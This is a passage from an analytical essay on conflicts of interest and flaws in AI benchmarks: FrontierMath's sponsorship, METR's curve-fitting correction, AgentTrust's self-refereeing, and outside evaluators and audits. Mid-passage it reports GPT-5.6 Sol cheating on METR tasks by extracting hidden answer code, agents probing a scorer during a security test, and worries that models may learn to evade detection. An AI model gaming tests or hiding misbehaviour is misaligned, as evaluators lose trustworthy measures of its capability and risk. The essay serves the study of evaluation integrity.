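OpenAI's models compete on both tests. For example, OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, which the Center for AI Safety reproduced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. A developer in this position could audit tests when its scores stall and leave them alone while its scores rise. The first audit fits that pattern, since slow progress prompted it, but the second doesn't, because scores on SWE-bench Pro were rising quickly.

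### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath from original problems by expert mathematicians. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns them and has access to the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch AI kept the right to evaluate any model and publish the results.

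Many people learned of this arrangement late. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to it and pointed to press reports from November 2024 that the problems were kept unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. An Epoch AI employee replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or the data access until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI benefited because it could promote o3 with a score on a respected outside test while few readers knew that it owned the questions.

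OpenAI has said that it didn't use FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. The held-out problems could help check this, since a model that had benefited from access to the other solutions should do worse on them. But bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out during the dispute that the held-out set did not exist yet. The plan was for 50 problems, and a score near 50% on that many has a standard error of about 7 points, so only a large advantage would be distinguishable from chance.

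In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that its AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. It promised corrected scores after people had checked the flags. Epoch AI released the corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, on 12 June, addressing errors in 42% of the problems. The new version has 338 problems, 295 of them in the three easier tiers.

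Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that scores rose for models in general, but their ranking stayed much the same. One would expect this if most of the errors made correct answers count as wrong. If a third of the answers in a marking key are wrong, every perfect mathematician scores only 67%. The old scores therefore ranked the models reasonably well, but were a poor guide to how much mathematics they could do.

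The revision didn't obviously help OpenAI, the benchmark's sponsor. Claude Fable 5, from its competitor Anthropic, took first place with 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on the hardest. Epoch AI now states OpenAI's support on the benchmark's page and publishes a list of its other funders. The list includes $70,000 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025. Using other funders' money for repairs seems sensible when the sponsor's models are on the leaderboard, though the list doesn't show who paid for the 2026 revision.

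### METR's fitting mistake

METR's time horizon depends on a statistical model as well as a set of tasks. METR gives an agent about 230 tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the agent's results:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

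Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalised large values of the slope β, which made every curve too shallow. A strong agent passes most of the tasks, and a shallow curve fitted to those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the agent's time horizon, h, came out too high. For weak agents, h tended to come out too low. METR (2026) explained in a post on its modelling assumptions that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR doesn't say who noticed the mistake, which seems to date from the measure's introduction in March 2025.

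The mistake had made the growth in AI capability look a little faster than it was. METR's graph of that growth has attracted a lot of attention, so an organisation that cared only about publicity would have had little reason to correct the mistake. METR recorded the correction in the public change log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and listed it among the quarter's work in its *Progress Report* (2026).

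It also published what other choices would have done to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that then had the longest horizon:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Published method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
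| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks odd because giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallow, and without them it can fall more steeply. METR considers the adjustment for task lengths very uncertain. When it expanded the test in January, it disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

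The published figure is the highest in the table. METR was following its existing method, and it found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed within the figure's wide margin of error. But a reader who saw only "12 hours" would not guess that most of the alternatives were lower. In a note METR (2026) published in January, one of the measure's main authors had already warned that many people overstate the measure's precision.

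In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an outside critic identified 35 task families in METR's original test and found that 21 had public tasks or public solutions, so models might have seen them in training. For the newer version, METR counted 28 public tasks among the 157 from the same collection. Part of the gap arises because the critic counted families and METR counted individual tasks. Removing the public tasks changed the horizon by no more than 10% for most models. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, mostly because of a handful of long research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the estimate is noisy because there are so few of them.

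### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Deciding what counts as success can matter much more than choosing the curve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

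Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which four succeed without cheating, three succeed by cheating and three fail. The table shows the model's success rate under different ways of counting the cheating attempts, alongside METR's real estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
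| Discard | 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which understates a model's capability if it took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates capability if the model had no honest way to solve the task. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR published the figures from all three methods and considers none of them robust.

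The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. METR also decides which attempts count as cheating. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before settling the score. METR says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Because its own measurement was unreliable, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far beyond existing systems and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on figures from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

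OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When the model attacks the scorer

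GPT-5.6 Sol found loopholes that METR's staff had left open, which fits the view that the main threat to a metric now comes from the party being tested. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

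Models also have more chances to find loopholes in a test than its evaluators do, because a model can look for one in every run, while an evaluator may spend a few weeks looking. A model's attempts can help the evaluator when they are visible, since they show what to repair.

However, evaluators who wait for models to expose a benchmark's flaws will miss some of them. Models exploit only the flaws that help them, so their cheating wouldn't have revealed the errors in FrontierMath or METR's mistaken penalty, and it would have been a poor way to find tests that reject correct code. Finding these flaws took deliberate checking, some of it with AI tools. Evaluators also can't count on seeing every exploit. METR worries that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

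### Owners who stay silent

These cases show that owners can find and publish serious flaws in their own tests, even when the correction lowers an impressive figure or helps a competitor. They can't show how often owners do so, because the sample leaves out those who found a flaw and kept quiet and those who never looked. The second group is probably large, since four of the five benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed had never updated their tests. BenchJack's success against nine of ten agent benchmarks also suggests that flaws are much more common than published corrections.

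Checking a benchmark for flaws is also expensive. OpenAI could pay six engineers to review each of 138 problems, but an academic team often can't afford that. The organisations in these cases face more outside scrutiny than most benchmark builders, which gives them more reason to disclose flaws.

The timing could make the disclosures look less generous, because an owner loses little by discrediting a test that is nearly saturated. Both SWE-bench tests had top scores of about 80% when OpenAI withdrew its support, and METR described its own tasks as nearly saturated around the time of its correction. But flaws are also easier to see at that stage, because they can account for a larger share of the failures. A model that scores 30% on SWE-bench Verified fails 350 of the 500 problems, and the 82 problems known to be flawed can make up at most 23% of those failures. When a model scores 80%, it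 fails only 100 problems, and the flawed ones can make up as many as 82% of them. An honest owner who investigated whenever failures looked strange would therefore also find most of the flaws late.

Evaluators can leave single results unpublished, as well as whole benchmarks. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. It also lists some recent models that have no figure, which in May 2026 included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR gives general reasons for these gaps, such as limited capacity, but doesn't explain each one.

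## How evaluation teams separate building from breaking

Few benchmark owners publish an account of how they separate building from breaking, and much of the evidence about everyday practice therefore comes from interviews. Li and colleagues found that the industry benchmark developers they interviewed didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems. They relied on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which one developer described as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts".

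Their opinions of public safety benchmarks were mixed at best. The developer who suspected companies of publishing benchmarks for publicity also said that nobody knows what should happen after a bad score. Another developer thought benchmarks could give developers "a false sense" of safety because she had often found them poor. Removing commercial influence would address only the suspicion about publicity.

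The one developer who regularly updated his benchmark estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. He thought a test prompt was valid only until he shared it, because models would soon learn it. He therefore treated repairs as recurring work.

In *More than Marketing?* (2025), Hardy and colleagues interviewed people who use benchmarks or have decided not to. According to Li and colleagues, these people generally knew the limitations of benchmarks and often considered them insufficient for making decisions. Many teams build internal tests that they find more relevant but rarely share. If this is typical, companies do much of the breaking and repairing internally, where outsiders can't check it.

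Five interviews can't show how common these practices are, and the interviewees may have described their work flatteringly. The questions were also mainly about how benchmarks go out of date, not conflicts of interest.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only risks defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Only 72 (34%) appear to include a list of the risks they don't cover. (The review's wording is "the risks they uncover", but the surrounding advice is about documenting blind spots.) Listing known gaps is probably the easiest way for builders to start breaking their own benchmark, but most seem not to do it. The review doesn't establish whether those builders knew about the gaps.

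### A separate breaking team and a referee

The most direct remedy is to have one team build the benchmark and another try to break it. For the 100 harmful requests, the first team would write the requests and the judge's instructions. The second team, which had no part in the design, would look for missing attacks and for answers that the judge grades incorrectly. A referee from neither team would decide which findings count. For example, the referee could read 40 answers that the second team thinks were misgraded, mixed with 40 random ones, without knowing how each was chosen or graded.

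The breaking team counteracts the builders' attachment to their benchmark and is less likely to share their assumptions. A referee is needed because the breakers can also be biased towards their own side, as forensic experts were when their scores shifted towards the side they thought had hired them. The arrangement requires extra salaries, and the breakers need time to learn what the builders already know.

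Good indirect evidence supports using different attackers. Outside testers broke defences that had survived their authors' attacks, and repairs to KernelBench that mostly stopped one company's model did nothing against another's. But those attackers differed from the authors in skill and resources as well as independence. No study covered here compares benchmark teams with and without a separate breaking team, or tests whether a referee improves the result.

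A separate team can also be less independent than it looks. In December 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. CSET reported afterwards that a company's predictions about a model's effects shape who joins the red team and which scenarios it tests. If builders write the breakers' instructions, the breakers may overlook the same problems the builders did.

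CSET suggests that tests of a model's safeguards could always include a version of the model without them. Testing this version would also show whether the breakers can find a weakness known to be there.

### Budgets and scoring rules fixed in advance

Before testing starts, a team can write down how many hours it will spend, how many tries each request gets, which judge it will use and what counts as a success. This makes it harder to stop when the score looks good or to choose a convenient scoring rule afterwards. In the earlier example with ten equally defensible versions of a benchmark, choosing the highest score added about three points.

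A plan can set the amount of effort, such as 20 working days and 50 tries per request, and leave the methods open, since attackers invent adaptive attacks as they learn about the system. If someone finds a serious flaw on day 21, the team should still report it, but separately.

Plans are more useful if outsiders can verify that nobody changed them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared testing platform called PeerBench, on which test writers commit to their questions and answers by publishing a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. This lets the writers keep the questions secret during the test and later prove they didn't alter them.

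The same method would work for the judge's instructions and the attack plan. However, a hash proves only that a file existed, not that it was the only one. A team could register five plans and reveal only the one with the best result, so a public register would have to show how many plans each team had filed.

The case for fixing rules in advance is mostly statistical. Wohnig and colleagues offer a position paper and a prototype, but no experiment showing that committed tests give more accurate scores.

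### Bounties for outsiders

A bounty pays outsiders to find flaws, which brings in people with different skills and assumptions. It also gives builders a reason to look for flaws first, because outsiders are more likely to expose any they miss. A larger reward should also keep people searching longer, according to the earlier model of when they stop.

The best evidence comes from the competition described by Nasr and colleagues, in which a crowd broke cases that an automated search had failed to break. The competition is weaker evidence that a crowd would find flaws in a metric, because participants would have to understand how the score works and may have less to show for the effort.

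Somebody has to check the submissions, and builders have a reason to reject ones that embarrass them. Yu and colleagues recommend a portal that validates each submission, adds it to a numbered version of the benchmark and credits the contributor. If a bounty pays only for successful jailbreaks, participants will want success to be defined loosely. Also paying for proof that a jailbreak counted as successful was harmless would balance that incentive.

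An unclaimed bounty may mean that the benchmark is sound or that nobody tried to break it. To help readers tell which, organisers need to report how many people took part and roughly how long they spent.

### Private questions and a public design

Keeping test items private makes it harder for developers to train on them, and in theory can also encourage developers to fix problems the evaluator hasn't listed. Truong and colleagues illustrate the risk of public questions with GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones. The newer problems could have been harder, but memorisation is a plausible explanation for such a large gap.

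They propose a compromise in which a test's content stays hidden but its design is published. The SAT, the American college admissions exam, works roughly like this. Its owner keeps live questions secret but publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST, the US standards agency, which has no competing product to sell, tests face-recognition software on images that vendors never see, then publishes its methods and an error analysis.

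Scale AI's position is more awkward because it ranks models on private questions but also supplies training data to developers, so some models may have been trained on similar tasks. The company's announcement *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an agreement with the US government's AI safety institute to develop tests jointly. Scale would run the tests, and developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. Scale is separate from the developers it tests, but it helps build the tests and may have those developers as customers.

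Benchmark questions are also harder to keep secret than school exam questions. To test a commercial chatbot, the evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Wohnig and colleagues therefore propose replacing a fixed share of the questions in each round and publishing the old ones. Outsiders can then look for flaws in the published questions, but only after those questions have affected a score.

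Outsiders can check a benchmark faster if the evaluator reveals a random sample of current requests. If 20 of the 100 requests are badly written, a sample of 10 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only five are bad, the chance is 42%. Outsiders will probably notice a widespread problem but may miss a rare one.

Even when a benchmark's questions are private, developers can choose which results to publish. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots, and published only the strongest. Evaluators could prevent this by publishing every result and requiring developers to register each test in advance.

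### More than one judge

Using several judges reduces the effect of any one person's opinions or any one model's errors. This helps less when the judges make the same mistakes, as the widely used jailbreak judges described earlier sometimes did.

Human judges are expensive, and even experts can disagree. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues had built a mental health benchmark and found that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He used training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring their answers closer together.

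Discussing labels as a group can make them more consistent, but it can also hide real disagreement. If one confident psychiatrist persuades four others, the team has five matching labels but not five independent opinions. A simple precaution is to save everyone's labels from before the discussion. Another interviewee thought benchmarks should include the range of views, since people in different cultures can disagree about what counts as a harmful stereotype.

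For the 100 requests, a team could publish two scores, one that counts an answer as unsafe if any judge flags it and one that requires a majority. A large gap would show that the result depends heavily on whose definition of harm the team adopts. However, two scores are less convenient to report than one.

### Change logs and disclosure

A change log lists each revision, the reason for it and its effect on earlier scores. It makes it harder to change a benchmark without telling users, and it helps readers avoid comparing scores from different versions. MLCommons tries to manage this second problem through its rules on revisions. Li and colleagues point out that software libraries have conventions for numbering versions and warning users about retired ones, while benchmarks have no equivalent.

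Keeping a log takes little effort, but most logs would leave out the revisions that a team tried and rejected. A fuller log would include the score under each rejected judge, so readers could see whether the team had picked a convenient judge. METR's correction shows that readers can learn of an owner's mistake from a log, though the organisation had to be willing to record it.

Disclosing effort helps readers interpret a clean result, and disclosing funding helps specialists see which results deserve a closer look. But the experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that disclosure shouldn't be the only safeguard.

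In their review, Yu and colleagues estimate how often people might encounter harmful answers by multiplying a model's rate of non-refusal by how common each type of request is. Their formula and figures give about 0.0015 for violence and extremism and 0.0090 for sexual content, but their table lists 0.0115 and 0.0012, which reverses the order of the two categories. Readers can find this discrepancy because the table includes the inputs.

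CSET reports that workshop participants from every background wanted companies to be more open about red-teaming. It also acknowledges reasons for withholding details, such as trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers. Neither reason would usually prevent a team from publishing how many people did the red-teaming and for how long.

### AgentTrust and the problem of refereeing yourself

A small project can't always hire a separate team. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a safety system that a single researcher built and tested. The system checks each action an AI agent tries to take, such as deleting a file, and allows it, warns about it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Yang wrote the system's rules and two sets of test cases, and discusses the danger of "self-refereeing", in which a benchmark reflects the strengths of the system its author built.

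The paper lists three safeguards:

- The system's normal rules exclude four that recognise invented web addresses in the tests, such as evil.com.
- A second test set covers tools and programming languages missing from the original.
- All the test cases, labels and code are public, and Yang invites others to challenge the labels.

Excluding the four special rules lowered the score on the original 300 cases from 97.0% to 95.0%, and Yang uses the lower figure as the headline. This shows restraint, but it removes only one obvious kind of overfitting, because Yang also used those 300 cases to guide development of the other 170 rules. As the rules grew from 22 to 68, accuracy on the current test set rose from 44.3% to 94.0%. The new rules may have made the system much safer, but a score on the cases that guided them can't measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

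The second set has 630 cases, which Yang wrote after freezing the rules. But when a case exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. The paper acknowledges that the resulting score doesn't measure performance on unseen cases. Suppose the original rules handled 560 cases correctly, or 89%, and the new ones fixed another 49. The score would rise to 96.7%, the figure in the paper, but a fresh set would probably give a score between the two. The score before any repairs would be the most useful number.

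Some of the paper's figures also appear inconsistent. It lists 170 rules for both the version Yang froze and the later version, which was supposed to include the additions. The score on the second set is 96.7% in one table and 95.4% in two others, a difference of about eight cases. The four excluded rules could explain the gap, as they did for the original set. If so, the headline figure of 96.7% includes rules that Yang meant to exclude.

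The second set was still worth building, because it detected a weakness that the original benchmark almost entirely missed. When Yang switched off the part of the system that decodes disguised commands, nothing changed on the original 300 cases. On the second set, the share of dangerous actions that the system failed to stop rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Yang also reports that neither of his sets can test the part that detects attacks spread over several steps, because every test case stands alone.

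None of the three safeguards gives anyone but Yang control over the labels. He labelled the original cases using a written guide and recommends a study of whether other people would agree. The paper reports only the level of agreement he expects, not a measured one. Relying on one person's labels affects the comparison with other systems. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, scored 82.3% on the original set, and some of the points it lost were for raising concerns about commands that Yang considered routine. Another security expert might agree with some of the model's concerns.

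Publishing the data lets others test this, but nobody has to. A modest improvement would be to ask someone else to write and label 100 new cases, run the unchanged system on them once, and publish the result before fixing anything.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Large developers have the resources to separate building from breaking more formally. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

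Anthropic's arrangement with METR began to develop in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

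Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions. This is an important change from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say, partly because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

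The terms differ between evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle level at which evaluators would receive more information and could publish without approval.

Anthropic still chooses which evaluators get access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent. That should rule out a fee that depends on the findings, but an evaluator can also value its access, which harsh criticism might put at risk. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to consider how evaluators are selected as well as how they are paid, although it changed both at once.

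The company compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. The comparison is flattering, since a regulator sends those examiners, while METR came by agreement with the company it assesses. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs questions the scheme's scale, arguing that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Security companies may benefit from demand for larger audits, but his concern is reasonable.

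METR seems free to try to break the metric as well as apply it. Anthropic says evaluators must be able to notice when an evaluation fails, for instance because a model is pretending to be aligned. Under the reported terms, METR may publish criticism of Anthropic's practices, but it is not required to spend a set amount of time trying to break the company's tests. METR also builds its own benchmarks, and if it relies on them at Anthropic, someone outside METR should try to break them.

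### The White House accord and mandatory audits

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary, one-page agreement. Each company agrees to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The Jerusalem Post has since run the headline *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

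The table compares the accord with the two arrangements at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | What it examines | Where the findings go |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR can publish, with limited redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Publication needs Anthropic's approval |
| Auditor under the accord | Apparently each company | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | A committee of the company's board |

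Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards. They will presumably pay their auditors, as companies usually do, so an auditor could depend on a company for its fee while applying standards that the company helped write.

Checking whether a control works "as intended" can be a narrow task. Suppose a company wants its filter to block at least 95 of 100 harmful requests in a test. An auditor runs the test, counts 96 blocked requests and confirms that the filter works. The audit is accurate, but the filter may fail against an attack that the test leaves out. To discover such a failure, the auditor would need permission and time to attack the benchmark, including its requests, judge and threat model. The accord's reported terms neither guarantee nor forbid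 this.

Illinois is due to require independent audits from 2028. Companies could then no longer decline an audit, but they could still choose a lenient auditor unless the rules also covered selection, payment and the right to challenge the tests.

### The case against full separation

Completely separating building from breaking would waste much of what builders know about their benchmark's weak spots. An outsider might need weeks to find these, or might never find them. Builders can also be effective breakers, as Google's tests of Gemini and METR's correction showed.

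A more sensible division would have builders attack their own benchmark first, then give the breaking team their notes and answer its questions. The builders would not decide which flaws count or whether the breakers publish them. Reading the notes could lead breakers to focus on problems the builders already know about, so a few breakers could start without them.

The argument about access is strongest for models that a company hasn't released. Outsiders who can get hold of a product sometimes need little inside knowledge to find a problem with it. In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) recalls that researchers at West Virginia University uncovered Volkswagen's emissions problem by measuring cars on the road, without needing the engine software. Ferrara compares this with Meta's submission of an experimental model to a public leaderboard in April 2025, when it released a different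 version to the public. Outsiders could compare the two versions only because both were available.

Private tests create a conflict between secrecy and independent checking. Each additional breaker who sees the 100 requests could leak them. But if a confidentiality agreement prevents breakers from showing anyone the flawed requests they find, readers can't check the criticism and have to trust the breakers' account of the benchmark instead of the builders'.
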